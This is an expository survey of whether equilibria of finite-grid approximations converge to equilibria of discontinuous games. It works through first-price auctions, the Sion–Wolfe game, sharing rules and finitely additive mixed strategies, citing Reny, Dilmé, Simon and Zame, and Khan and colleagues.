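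The same is true for any small tick δ that divides 1 exactly, with bids of 1 and 1 − δ. As δ shrinks, the bids converge to (1, 1), which is not an equilibrium. The bidders tie there, so bidder 1's payoff drops from 1 to 1/2, and he could earn almost 1 again by bidding slightly more.

In this auction, a bidder who could gain by deviating in the limit could also gain nearly as much on fine grids. If bidder 1 or 2 could gain in the limit by bidding some amount a below his value, he could gain almost as much by bidding slightly more than a, choosing an amount that his rival bids with probability zero. Small changes in that bid or in the rival's strategy then have little effect on his payoff, so nearby bids on a fine grid earn nearly the same amount. The limit can therefore fail to be an equilibrium only if the equilibrium payoffs on the grids do not converge to the payoffs from the limit strategies.

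The auction has no pure equilibrium. If the bids differ, the winner would rather bid slightly less. If they are equal and below 2, bidder 1 would rather bid slightly more. If they are equal and at least 2, bidder 2 loses money. Bich and Laraki write that there is "no Nash equilibrium" in auctions like this one, but they are analysing pure strategies, and the statement is wrong if bidders may randomise.

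It does have mixed equilibria like the one in the auction that Feldman and colleagues describe, even though ties are now split evenly. In one of them, bidder 1 bids 1 and bidder 2 picks a bid uniformly from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Bidder 1 always wins and earns 1. A bid of b between 0.5 and 1 would earn him (2b − 1)(2 − b), which is less than 1. The winner and the price are the same as in the limit of the grid equilibria. The spread of bidder 2's bids just below 1 keeps bidder 1 from bidding less.

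Andreas Blume described an equilibrium of the same kind for price competition in 2003. Suppose two firms can supply one customer, who buys at the lower price if it is at most 3. Firm 1's cost is 1 and firm 2's cost is 2. If firm 1 charges 2 and firm 2 picks a price uniformly between 2 and 3, firm 1 sells for certain and earns 1. At a higher price p, up to 3, it would sell with probability 3 − p and earn (p − 1)(3 − p) on average, which is less than 1. Firm 2 sells nothing, but it could sell only by charging 2 or less, which would earn it no profit. As in the auction, the usual claim that there is no equilibrium is true only of pure strategies.

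Some grid equilibria of the auction do converge to the mixed equilibrium. On a grid of tenths, let bidder 1 bid 1 and bidder 2 bid 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. Bidder 1's best alternative is 0.9, which wins with probability 0.9 and earns 0.99 on average, less than he earns by bidding 1. The same construction works on finer grids, and bidder 2's strategy converges weakly to the uniform one. So whether the limit is an equilibrium depends on which equilibrium one selects on each grid.

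Other selections lead to other prices. If bidder 2 bids 1.5 and bidder 1 bids one tick more, neither can gain by changing his bid on a fine grid, although bidder 2 would lose money if he won. Bich and Laraki show that the limits of pure ε-equilibria as ε shrinks to zero include a tie at every price between the two values.

### Conditions on the sum of payoffs

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published the first widely used conditions for discontinuous games in 1986. In Reny's description, players choose actions from compact convex sets, such as intervals, and have bounded payoffs that satisfy three assumptions.

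- Against any given actions of the others, a player loses almost nothing if he replaces his action with a random one from a small enough neighbourhood of it.
- Payoffs jump only where players' actions are equal, or are linked by one of finitely many similar relations.
- The sum of the players' payoffs never drops at a limit. If a sequence of action profiles converges, the sum at the limit is at least as large as the limit of the sums.

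Under these assumptions, every limit of grid equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game, whatever sequence of fine grids one uses.

The assumptions about neighbourhoods and equal actions prevent payoffs to deviations from jumping up. Suppose a player considers an action a in the limit. The other players' limiting strategies can put positive probability on at most countably many actions, so almost every action near a leads to a tie with probability zero. Randomising over a small neighbourhood of a earns almost as much as a, so at least one of these tie-free actions does too. Payoffs jump at that action with probability zero, so nearby actions on a fine grid earn almost the same.

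It follows that no action earns player i more than v_i in the limit. Each player's limiting strategy is a mixture of actions, so u_i(σ) is at most v_i for every i. But the sum of the players' payoffs cannot drop at the limit, so u_i(σ) = v_i for every i. Since no action earns any player more than this, σ is an equilibrium.

In the two-bidder all-pay auction with equal values, the sum of the payoffs is the value of the prize minus the two bids, so it changes continuously with the bids. The auction has many grid equilibria, and they all converge to uniform bidding, the only equilibrium of the continuous game. If the prize is worth N ticks, the probabilities of neighbouring bids add up to 2/N, so the chance that a bidder bids at most k ticks is within 1/N of its value under uniform bidding. Equilibria in which both bidders bid only odd numbers of ticks look quite different from uniform bidding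 on any one grid, but they also converge to it.

The first-price auction with values 2 and 1 violates the assumption about the sum of the payoffs. The payoffs add up to about 1 when bidder 1 wins at a price near 1, but only to 1/2 when the bidders tie at 1, because the item then goes to the bidder who values it less half the time.

In 1987 Leo Simon pointed out that the sum of payoffs may drop at a limit, as long as some player's payoff rises, by any amount, whenever another's drops. This condition is enough for the argument above if it also holds for mixed strategies. No player i's payoff in σ exceeds v_i, so none has risen, and therefore none has dropped.

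Reny gives an example in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and get nothing unless both choose 1, in which case player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 1. The sum of their payoffs drops from 0 to −1, but Simon's condition holds because player 2 gains. In the auction with values 2 and 1, a tie at a price of 0.8 also satisfies the condition, because bidder 2 gains a half chance of winning an item worth more to him than he pays. The grid equilibria (1, 1 − δ) converge to a tie at a price of 1, where Simon's condition fails because bidder 2 gains nothing from that chance.

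### Better-reply security

Reny's 1999 condition, better-reply security, guarantees an equilibrium without requiring a grid. A player can secure a payoff at a profile if he has one strategy that gives him at least that payoff even when the others change their strategies slightly. Suppose a sequence of profiles converges to σ and each player i's payoff converges to v_i. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever such a σ is not an equilibrium, some player i can secure more than v_i at σ.

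Which player can do this may depend on the payoffs. Suppose two firms with no costs both charge a price of 1, and each considers cutting its price to 0.9. If the first firm instead charges 0.99, it already has all the customers, so only the second firm gains from the cut. If the second firm is the one charging 0.99, only the first gains.

Better-reply security covers a case that Simon's condition misses. In the first-price auction with values between 1 and 3, both bidders' payoffs drop from 5/8 to 1/2 when their bids converge to 1. But a bidder can secure more than 5/8 by always bidding 9/8, because he earns at least 6/7 × (2 − 9/8) = 3/4 on average if his rival bids less than that with probability at least 6/7. In 1999 Reny proved that many first-price auctions are better-reply secure.

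The review contains a short proof that a slightly weaker condition than better-reply security guarantees a mixed equilibrium in a compact game. Suppose a compact game satisfies the condition but has no mixed equilibrium. Then each profile of mixed strategies has a neighbourhood and a finite list of strategies such that, at every profile in the neighbourhood, some player gains by switching to a strategy on the list. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover all the profiles, so combining their lists gives one finite list that works everywhere. Let the players choose only from that list. By Nash's theorem, this finite game has an equilibrium, which is also a profile of mixed strategies in the original game. No player can gain from it by switching to a listed strategy, which contradicts the fact that some player can do so at every profile.

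This proof applies Nash's theorem to a finite game whose strategies are chosen as profitable deviations and may be mixed, rather than to a grid. It therefore shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that grid equilibria converge to one. For example, the game with the special action 1/3 is better-reply secure, because the player can always secure a payoff of 1 by choosing 1/3. Decimal grids omit that action, so on them he still chooses action 1 and earns half as much.

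A game may also have an equilibrium without being better-reply secure. The auction with values 2 and 1 has a mixed equilibrium but fails the condition. Its grid equilibria converge to (1, 1), with payoffs converging to 1 and 0. Bidder 1 cannot secure more than 1 there, because he has to bid more than 1 to be sure of beating a rival who bids 1, and bidder 2 cannot secure more than 0.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2012), in *Approximation results for discontinuous games with an application to equilibrium refinement*, adapt Reny's condition to grids. Their condition applies to any sequence of grid profiles that converges, along with its payoffs, to a profile that is not an equilibrium of the original game. On infinitely many of the grids, some player must be able to deviate to another grid action and earn at least a fixed amount more than his limiting payoff. This action may differ from grid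 to grid.

For pure strategies, Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that this condition holds exactly when every limit of ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero, is an equilibrium. If the condition holds and a sequence of profiles converges to a non-equilibrium, some player's possible gain from deviating does not shrink to zero, so the profiles cannot be ε-equilibria with ε going to zero. If the condition fails, every player's possible gain shrinks to zero along some sequence with a non-equilibrium limit, so that sequence does consist of ε-equilibria with ε going to zero. The condition is therefore close to a restatement of the desired conclusion, but it shows the least one has to check. They also prove that a version for mixed strategies is sufficient.

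One can instead choose the grids more carefully. *Strategic Approximations of Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2011) defines a strategic approximation as a countable list of actions such that, if a sequence of finite games eventually includes every action on the list, every limit of those games' equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. In the game with the special action, a list containing only 1/3 is enough, because the player chooses 1/3 as soon as the grid includes it.

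The auction with values 2 and 1 has no strategic approximation. Whatever bids are on the list, we can add them one by one to a shared grid that includes 1 and gets finer. On each grid, bidder 1 bidding 1 and bidder 2 bidding the highest amount below 1 is an equilibrium, so the bids again converge to (1, 1).

### Limits that do not depend on the grid

Even when the limit is not an equilibrium, it may be the same for every sequence of fine grids, and Dilmé asks when this happens. He calls a profile an approximable equilibrium for a sequence of grids if it is the limit of ε-equilibria of the grid games as ε goes to zero. He calls a game approximable if every sequence of fine grids has the same set of these limits.

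Finite grids approximate some games very badly, because the limit of the equilibria can depend on which points the grids contain. Suppose a single player chooses a number s from 0 to 1 and receives s if it is rational and −s if it is irrational. On a grid of rational numbers he chooses the largest, and on a grid of irrational numbers he chooses the smallest. As the grids get finer, his choice converges to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

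Dilmé proves that a game is approximable if it meets two conditions at every profile σ.

- On any sequence of fine grids, some grid profiles converge to σ with payoffs that converge to the payoffs at σ.
- Suppose two sequences of profiles converge to σ and have the same limiting payoffs. If some player can do better than his limiting payoff by deviating from one sequence, then, on any fine grids, some player can also do so by deviating from the other.

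To see why these conditions are enough, suppose ε-equilibria on grids of tenths, hundredths and so on converge to σ with certain limiting payoffs. Take another sequence of grids, such as halves, quarters and eighths. The condition on payoffs gives profiles on those grids with the same limits. If a player could keep gaining by deviating from these new profiles, the condition on deviations would imply that some player could keep gaining on the decimal grids, which contradicts the choice of ε-equilibria there. So the new profiles are also ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero.

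Standard auctions with known values meet the condition on payoffs because an evenly split tie gives each bidder a payoff halfway between winning and losing. Suppose two bidders tie at 0.5 in the original auction, but their grids have no bid in common. Bidder 1 can bid slightly above 0.5 half the time and slightly below it the other half. If both of these bids are further from 0.5 than bidder 2's bid, bidder 1 wins half the time, and both bidders' payoffs converge to those of the tie as the grids get finer.

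To meet the condition on deviations, a bidder who gains by beating his rivals must be able to do so on every fine grid. If their bids converge to 0.5, he can choose grid bids that approach 0.5 from above slowly enough to stay higher than theirs. This fails only at the highest permitted bid. Dilmé sets that bid at 1 and assumes that no bidder values the item at more than 1, so nobody gains by winning there in a first-price auction. Price competition works the same way, except that the lowest price wins and the price that no firm can undercut is too low to earn a profit.

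Dilmé's general proposition requires that winning a tie at the highest bid not increase a bidder's payoff. His draft lists all-pay auctions as an example, but they do not meet this requirement, because a bidder who has already paid 1 still gains the whole prize if he wins. The conclusion still holds for all-pay auctions, because a bidder who pays about 1 for a prize worth at most 1 cannot earn more than about zero, and he can earn that on any fine grid by bidding close to 0.

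The condition on deviations fails in the game where the larger number from 0 to 1 wins and a win is worth the same at every number. If player 1 chooses 1 − 4/n and player 2 chooses 1 − 3/n, both numbers converge to 1 as n grows. Player 2 always wins, but player 1 could win by choosing 1 − 2/n instead. If player 2 chooses 1 − 1/n, the limits are the same, but player 1 can no longer win if his grid stops at 1 − 2/n.

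The result depends on the grid. If both players can choose 1, both do so in the only equilibrium, and each wins half the time. If player 1's numbers go up to 0.98 and player 2's go up to 0.99, player 2 can always win by choosing 0.99. Player 1 then loses whatever he chooses, so it is an equilibrium for player 1 to choose 0 and player 2 to choose 0.99. As grids of this kind get finer, this equilibrium converges to (0, 1), which is not an equilibrium of the original game because player 1 would rather choose 1 and tie.

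The auction with values 2 and 1 meets Dilmé's conditions once all amounts are divided by 2 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The misleading limit in which both bid 1 therefore appears on every sequence of fine grids, whether or not they are evenly spaced, including grids on which the bidders cannot tie. Approximability guarantees that the choice of grid does not affect the set of limits, but the limits need not be equilibria of the original game.

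Dilmé also shows that, in games that meet his conditions, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when it is a limit of ε-equilibria whose payoffs converge to the payoffs at the profile itself. In these games, it is therefore enough to check that the payoffs converge in this way. The mixed equilibrium passes this test, but the tie at 1 fails because bidder 1's payoff converges to 1 and is only 1/2 at the tie.

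Dilmé published a later version, *Limit-of-All-Finite equilibria in infinite normal-form games* (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. According to the University of Bonn's notice, the article calls a profile a limit-of-all-finite equilibrium if it is a limit of ε-equilibria along every sequence of fine grids. Its main result, like the draft's, gives conditions under which a limit along one sequence is a limit along all of them. Both versions use price competition, wars of attrition and standard auctions as examples. The published article gives separate conditions under which these limits coincide with the equilibria of the original game.

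### Can grids reach every equilibrium?

A grid method could also miss equilibria of the original game. *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* (Dilmé, 2026) proves that, for any equilibrium σ of a game with compact action sets and bounded payoffs, there is a sequence of finite games with equilibria that converge to σ. The grids in this sequence become ever finer, and the payoffs differ from the original ones by an amount that shrinks to zero. The theorem allows almost any jumps in payoffs, requiring only that expected payoffs be well defined.

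The proof builds the grids by random sampling.

1. Draw a large number of actions, m, from each player's equilibrium strategy. Each player's grid consists of his sampled actions and the first n points of a fixed list that comes close to every action.
2. Let each player choose one of his m sampled actions at random, with equal probability. An action drawn twice counts twice.
3. Check how the grid actions do against these sampled strategies. In the original equilibrium, every action a player uses earns him his equilibrium payoff V, and no action earns more. If m is large enough, sampling changes each of these payoffs by at most 1/n, with high probability. Each sampled action then earns between V − 1/n and V + 1/n, and no listed action earns more than V + 1/n.
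4. Adjust the payoffs. Add to each sampled action whatever it needs to earn exactly V + 1/n, which is at most 2/n. No grid action now earns more than the sampled ones, so the sampled strategies are an exact equilibrium of the adjusted game.

More samples make any one large error much less likely, but they also add more actions to check. Dilmé uses a concentration inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of many independent draws is far from its expected value. The chance of each error falls exponentially with m, while the number of possible errors grows only in proportion to m. For two players with payoffs between −1 and 1 and n = 10, his bound on the total chance of any such error is below 1 when m = 4,000. The proof needs only one set of samples without these errors, and a total chance below 1 guarantees that one exists.

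Sampling works for discontinuous payoffs because the average of a bounded function over many random draws converges to its true average even if the function jumps. Weak convergence alone guarantees that averages converge only for continuous functions. In the auction with values 2 and 1, for example, samples from bidder 2's mixed strategy are all below 1, so bidder 1 still always wins when he bids 1.

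The samples come from σ, so building the grid requires already knowing the equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't help find it. The theorem also doesn't apply to grids chosen in advance. In the game with the special action 1/3, for example, every sample is 1/3, which no decimal grid contains.

The adjustment to payoffs is also necessary, even in some games with continuous payoffs. In Dilmé's counterexample, each of two players chooses −1, 0 or one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A player who chooses a positive number a gets a² if the other chooses 1, and −2a if the other chooses a/2. In every other case he gets 0. These payoffs are continuous because they shrink to zero as a does.

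In one equilibrium, each player chooses −1 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4, and each positive number a with probability a/4. A player who chooses a positive number a gains a² × 1/4 from the chance that the other player chooses 1, and loses 2a × a/8 from the chance that the other chooses a/2. These amounts cancel. Every action earns zero, so neither player can gain by switching.

No sequence of equilibria on finite grids converges to this one if the payoffs stay the same. In any grid equilibrium close enough to it, both players must choose −1 and 1 with positive probability. Since −1 always earns zero, no other action on the grid can earn more than zero. Let a be the smallest positive number on player 1's grid. Choosing a earns a² whenever player 2 chooses 1, so player 2's grid must contain a/2 to offset this gain. Player 2's smallest positive number is therefore less than a.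 By the same argument with the players exchanged, player 1's smallest positive number must be less than player 2's, which is a contradiction.

A tiny change in payoffs removes the problem. Suppose we give both grids the same smallest positive number, a, and move the probability on all smaller positive numbers to the action 0. If we also reduce the payoff for choosing a against 1 from a² to 0, every action earns zero again, so the strategies are an exact equilibrium. If we leave the payoffs unchanged, a player can gain a²/4 by switching to a, which is 1/256 when a = 1/8.

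## What does the limit mean when it is not an equilibrium of the original game?

In the first-price auction with values 2 and 1, grid equilibria can converge to a tie at a price of 1, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. The payoffs still converge to 1 and 0, which match a sensible outcome where bidder 1 wins at a price of about 1. In the location game, the payoffs converge to 0.8 and 0.2 in the same way. In the Sion–Wolfe game, which has no equilibrium and no close approximation to one, even the limiting payoff depends on the grid.

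### The Sion–Wolfe game on a grid

In this game the maximiser gets −1 if the minimiser's number y exceeds his own number x by less than 1/2, 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its lower value is 1/3 and its upper value is 3/7. In *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Aspect and Ewerhart divide the interval into n equal parts and let both players pick only the endpoints of these parts.

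If n is even and at least 4, the value of the grid game is 2/5. Let g be the last grid point before 1/2. The players use only the numbers in this table, which shows the maximiser's payoffs.

| | y = g | y = 1/2 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = g | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The maximiser picks 0, g and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the minimiser picks g, 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities. Picking 0 against the minimiser's strategy earns −1/5 + 0 + 3/5 = 2/5, and picking g or 1 also earns 2/5. Neither player can do better by picking any other number on the grid.

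As the grid gets finer, g converges to 1/2. In the limit, the maximiser picks 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, while the minimiser picks 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. In the original game these strategies give an average payoff of 0.36, not 0.4, and either player could do better by switching. The maximiser could raise the average to 0.6 by picking 0, and the minimiser could lower it to 0.2 by picking 1.

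If n is odd, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the tie at that difference disappears and the value rises to 3/7. On an even grid, the minimiser could use 1/2 to beat g and tie with 0. With n = 9, 1/2 is not on the grid, and 5/9 still beats 4/9 but loses to 0, so one entry in the table changes from 0 to 1.

Aspect and Ewerhart also try three ways of restoring the missing tie. Each changes the payoff only for pairs of numbers whose difference is half a tick away from 1/2. The table shows the maximiser's payoffs for such pairs when n = 9, but the values are the same for every odd n from 5 up.

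| Payoffs | y − x = 4/9 | y − x = 5/9 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Tie in both cases | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Adjusted in the minimiser's favour | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Adjusted in the maximiser's favour | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The payoff adjustments move the value across the whole range from 1/3 to 3/7 and, in one case, beyond it. They look harmless because, as the grid gets finer, the pairs with adjusted payoffs close in on the line where the original payoff already jumps.

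### Why the value can be 1/2

The battlefield version of the game explains the value of 1/2. The minimiser has half an army stationed at the second battlefield, but if each army has nine soldiers, half an army is four and a half soldiers. The adjustment in the maximiser's favour rounds this down to four, and the one in the minimiser's favour rounds it up to five.

These grid games have values 1/2 and 1/3, the same as the continuous games in which the stationed force is slightly below and slightly above half an army, respectively. So 1/2 is the correct value of a different game, one with a slightly smaller stationed force.

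The maximiser gains from the smaller stationed force. In the original game, y = 1/2 ties with 0 and beats everything between 0 and 1/2. The maximiser can tie with it by picking 1/2, but that choice earns him 0 against y = 1. With four soldiers stationed, y = 4/9 ties with 0 and beats everything between 0 and 4/9. The maximiser can tie with it by picking 4/9, which earns him 1 against y = 1. He can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by picking 0, 4/9 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

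With the original payoffs and an even n, the value lies between 1/3 and 3/7, because each player has a strategy on the grid that is optimal in the original game. The maximiser guarantees at least 1/3 by picking 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The minimiser keeps the expected payoff to at most 3/7 with the same strategy as in the original game, replacing 1/4 with any other grid point between 0 and 1/2 if 1/4 is not on the grid.

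Aspect and Ewerhart generalise this reasoning by breaking the gap between the grid value and the upper value into four changes.

1. Let the maximiser use every number from 0 to 1 while the minimiser stays on the grid. The value can only rise.
2. Let the minimiser use every number too. The upper value can only fall.
3. Wherever the adjusted payoff is below the original one, raise it to the original. The upper value can only rise.
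4. Wherever the adjusted payoff is above the original one, lower it to the original. The upper value can only fall.

A similar list with the players' roles exchanged leads from the grid value to the lower value. When n is even, the whole gap comes from restricting the players to the grid. If only the minimiser has to stay on the grid, the maximiser can pick a number between g and 1/2, which raises the value from 2/5 to 3/7. If only the maximiser has to stay on the grid, the minimiser can pick such a number, and the value falls to 1/3. When n is odd and the payoffs favour the maximiser, letting the players leave the grid doesn't change the value, so the whole drop from 1/2 to 3/7 comes from restoring the original payoffs.

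If the payoffs are continuous and nobody adjusts them, all these differences vanish as the grid gets finer, as Ville showed in 1938.

### Choosing the payoffs at a jump

Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, argue that payoffs typically jump because the economic problem leaves something undetermined, such as which of two identical shops a customer visits. They therefore treat the sharing rule, which settles such cases, as part of the solution instead of part of the game. A solution is a sharing rule together with a mixed-strategy profile that is an equilibrium under that rule, and they prove that one always exists.

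Bich and Laraki require the action sets to be compact, with a distance defined on them, and the payoffs to be bounded. At each profile, the new payoffs must be a limit of the original payoffs at nearby profiles, or an average of such limits. Payoffs therefore change only where the original payoffs jump. If the sum of the players' payoffs is continuous, the rule leaves the total at each profile unchanged and can only change how it is divided.

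In the location game, payoffs jump only when both firms open at 0.8. Firm 1 gets a share close to 0.8 at nearby profiles and 0.5 at the tie itself, so its share under the rule can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. Only 0.8 makes the tie an equilibrium, because firm 1 can get almost that much by moving slightly to the left. The solution therefore gives the firms 0.8 and 0.2 at the tie. Bich and Laraki describe such a division as giving each competitor its natural market share, the customers on its own side of the border.

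They also prove that any limit of ε-equilibria, together with its limiting payoffs, is an equilibrium under some sharing rule. For example, in the auction with values 2 and 1, a tie at a price of 1 is an equilibrium if bidder 1 wins it.

Sharing rules can also give the Sion–Wolfe game an equilibrium. The limit of the equilibria on even grids becomes one if three payoffs change.

| Pair | Original payoff | New payoff | What happens on the grid |
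|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | The minimiser is equally likely to be at g, where the maximiser gets −1, or at 1/2, where he gets 0 |
| x = 1/2, y = 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | The maximiser is at g, and gets 0 against g and −1 against 1/2 |
| x = 1/2, y = 1 | 0 | 1 | The maximiser is at g, and gets 1 |

With these payoffs, picking 0 earns the maximiser 2/5 × (−1/2) + 3/5 × 1 = 2/5, as it does on the grid. Picking 1/2 or 1 earns the same, and neither player can gain by deviating. The new payoffs reflect which side of 1/2 the players were on, information that is lost in the limiting strategies.

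But other sharing rules give different results. If the minimiser wins every tied battle, the game has a value of 0. If the maximiser wins every tied battle, he can guarantee a payoff of 1 by picking 1. Both rules meet Simon and Zame's definition, so the definition alone does not determine what the players should expect to earn.

### Objections to sharing rules

The most direct objection is that changing the sharing rule changes the game. According to Khan and colleagues, this matters most in auctions, where the tie-breaking rule is an essential part of the game. We can't use an equilibrium under a different rule to predict how people will bid under the actual one unless someone proves that the rule makes no difference, which is possible for many auctions. In the location game, the new rule requires all customers to the left of 0.8 to choose firm 1 when the two shops are in the same place.

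A sharing rule can also lower the payoff from a player's best action. In the one-player game with the special action 1/3, the player gets 1 for choosing 1/3 and a/2 for choosing any other number a. Choosing a number close to 1/3 gives about 1/6, so a sharing rule may replace the payoff of 1 with 1/6. The player then chooses 1 and gets 1/2, although he could have got 1 in the original game.

*Nash equilibrium and generalized integration for infinite normal form games* (Stinchcombe, 2005) gives a two-player example. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets 2 if he chooses 0, and otherwise gets the number he chooses. Every positive number is therefore strictly dominated for him, meaning that he does better by choosing 0 whatever player 2 does. If player 2 chooses b, he gets 2 − b when player 1 chooses 0, and b otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose 0 and each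 get 2.

When player 1 chooses a small positive number, he gets almost nothing and player 2 gets b. A sharing rule may extend these payoffs to the case where player 1 chooses exactly 0. Both players then choose 1 and get 1, although in the original game player 1 could get 2 by choosing 0, whatever player 2 did.

Stinchcombe also objects that a sharing rule can settle different ties as though the same player had made different choices. Suppose the maximiser wins every tie in the Sion–Wolfe game. A payoff of 1 at x = 1/2 and y = 1 makes sense only if the maximiser's number is slightly below 1/2. A payoff of 1 when both pick 1/2 then requires the minimiser's number to be lower still, but a payoff of 1 at x = 0 and y = 1/2 requires it to be slightly above 1/2. The three payoffs that reproduce the grid value of 2/5 avoid this problem because they all fit the same account of where the players'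 numbers lie.

### Strategies that stay just under a number

In July 2026, Khan and colleagues proposed keeping the payoffs and changing what counts as a mixed strategy. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that if an infinite list of sets has no overlaps, the probability of landing in one of them is the sum of their separate probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finite lists.

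Finitely additive probabilities can represent a choice "just under 1/2". Such a strategy gives probability one to every interval from 1/2 − ε up to but not including 1/2, however small ε is. An ordinary, countably additive probability cannot do this. To see why, cut the interval from 0 up to 1/2 into pieces that end at 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on. The strategy gives each piece probability zero, because each piece ends before 1/2. Countable additivity would then give the whole interval probability zero instead of one.

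In the location game, it is an equilibrium for firm 1 to open just under 0.8 and firm 2 to open at 0.8. Firm 1's expected share is above 0.8 − ε for every positive ε and cannot exceed 0.8, so it is exactly 0.8. Firm 1 would earn less at any particular location to the left of 0.8, and only 0.5 at 0.8 itself. In the auction with values 2 and 1, it is similarly an equilibrium for bidder 1 to bid 1 and bidder 2 to bid just under 1.

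Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies, whatever the sets of players and actions. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any single action. They also show that if a game has ordinary ε-equilibria for every positive ε, some limit of these is an exact equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. For compact games with continuous payoffs, the finitely additive equilibria give the same payoffs as the ordinary ones.

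Finitely additive strategies can add an equilibrium with higher payoffs even when an ordinary equilibrium exists. In another of their examples, two players always receive the same payoff, and in the only ordinary equilibrium each gets 4. Each would get almost 6 if player 1 chose an option called β and both players chose numbers close to 1, but nothing if either number were exactly 1. With finitely additive strategies, both can choose just under 1, and this is an equilibrium that pays each of them 6.

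The existence proof for finitely many players relies on Nash's theorem and compactness.

1. Take any finite list of actions. By Nash's theorem, every finite grid that contains the list has an equilibrium. Collect all these equilibria and their limits.
2. Do the same for every other finite list. Any finitely many of these collections overlap, because a grid that contains all the actions on their lists has an equilibrium that belongs to each collection.
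3. The set of finitely additive probabilities is compact, so at least one profile belongs to all the collections at once.
4. Suppose a player considers deviating from this profile to an action a. Some list includes a, so grids that contain a have equilibria as close to the profile as we like. In those equilibria, the player could not gain by switching to a, so he cannot gain in the limit either.

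The last step works for discontinuous payoffs because Khan and colleagues replace weak convergence with a stricter definition that requires the average of every bounded function to converge, including payoffs that jump. A player's equilibrium payoff therefore cannot drop in the limit, and the payoff from a fixed deviation cannot jump up.

### Grids that eventually contain every action

The proof also requires the grids to eventually contain each possible deviation, not just points close to it. Khan and colleagues show why with a variant of Stinchcombe's example. Player 2 gets 2 for choosing 0, and otherwise gets the number he chooses. Player 1 gets the number he chooses if it is positive. If he chooses 0, he gets 2 when player 2 also chooses 0, and nothing otherwise.

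The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. The limit of the grid equilibria depends on which grids include that number.

| Grids | Limiting choices (player 1, player 2) | Limiting payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2's grids omit 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Only player 2's grids include 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Both players' grids include 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

All these grids can be made as fine as we like, but only grids that include 0 for both players give the right answer. The result in the Sion–Wolfe game also depends on which points the grids include. If the maximiser's grid includes 1 and the minimiser's grid stops slightly short of it, the maximiser can guarantee a payoff of 1 by choosing 1.

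No sequence of finite grids can include every number from 0 to 1, because the grids in a sequence together contain only countably many numbers. Khan and colleagues therefore use a more general kind of limit, called a net, which can run through all finite sets of actions. A property holds eventually if there is some finite set of actions such that the property holds for every finite set containing it. With such a net, each action is eventually on the grid, but computing equilibria on grids of tenths, hundredths and so on is not enough to reach these limits.

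### Several values for one zero-sum game

When the players have identical grids that eventually contain every action, the Sion–Wolfe game has value 2/5. Khan and colleagues find that the value is 1/3 if the minimiser's grid always has a point below 1/2 that is closer to 1/2 than any such point on the maximiser's grid. If the maximiser's grid always has the closer point, the value is 3/7, the same as when only the minimiser is restricted to a grid. All such grids eventually contain 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the players have strategies that keep the value between 1/3 and 3/7.

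Usually, all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs. If the maximiser earns 2/5 in one equilibrium, his strategy there must earn him at least 2/5 against anything the minimiser does, since otherwise the minimiser would deviate. He could not then earn only 1/3 in another equilibrium, because he could switch to that strategy.

This argument requires the players' separate strategies to determine a payoff, but finitely additive strategies may not do so. If both players pick just under 1/2, their strategies do not determine whose number is larger. Khan and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium as a joint probability over both players' actions. The players' choices must be independent under this joint probability, but several joint probabilities can meet this requirement and give different payoffs.

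These equilibria also protect a player only against deviations to fixed numbers. In the equilibrium with a value of 2/5, any fixed number below 1/2 is eventually further from 1/2 than g is, so picking it does not help. For each grid, however, the maximiser could raise his average payoff from 2/5 to 3/5 by leaving the grid and picking a number between g and 1/2. The minimiser could lower it to 1/5 in the same way. In the location game, the gain from leaving the grid shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, so a finitely additive equilibrium describes nearly optimal play in the original game. In the Sion–Wolfe game, it describes play that is optimal only if both players have to stay on their grids.

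### Whether the order of averaging matters

A more technical objection is that expected payoffs may not be well defined. Suppose that in the larger-number game a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and that each player uses a strategy that gives probability zero to every finite set of numbers. Each player's number is then larger than any given number with probability one.

If we fix player 1's number and average over player 2's, player 1 loses with probability one, whatever his number is, so his expected payoff is −1. If we fix player 2's number first, player 1 wins with probability one, so his expected payoff is 1. For ordinary probabilities and bounded payoffs like these, Fubini's theorem guarantees that the order does not matter. The theorem does not hold for finitely additive probabilities in general, and Stinchcombe gives further examples in which the two orders lead to different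 answers.

This problem led to an early mistake. In 1950, Samuel Karlin claimed to prove that a large class of zero-sum games has equilibria in finitely additive strategies. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample in which each player, averaging over his rival's choices first, expects a payoff of −1. Payoffs in a zero-sum game must sum to zero, so the players cannot both be right. Aspect and Ewerhart raise the same concern about the Sion–Wolfe game, where it is unclear who wins if both players bid as close as possible to 1/2 while staying below it.

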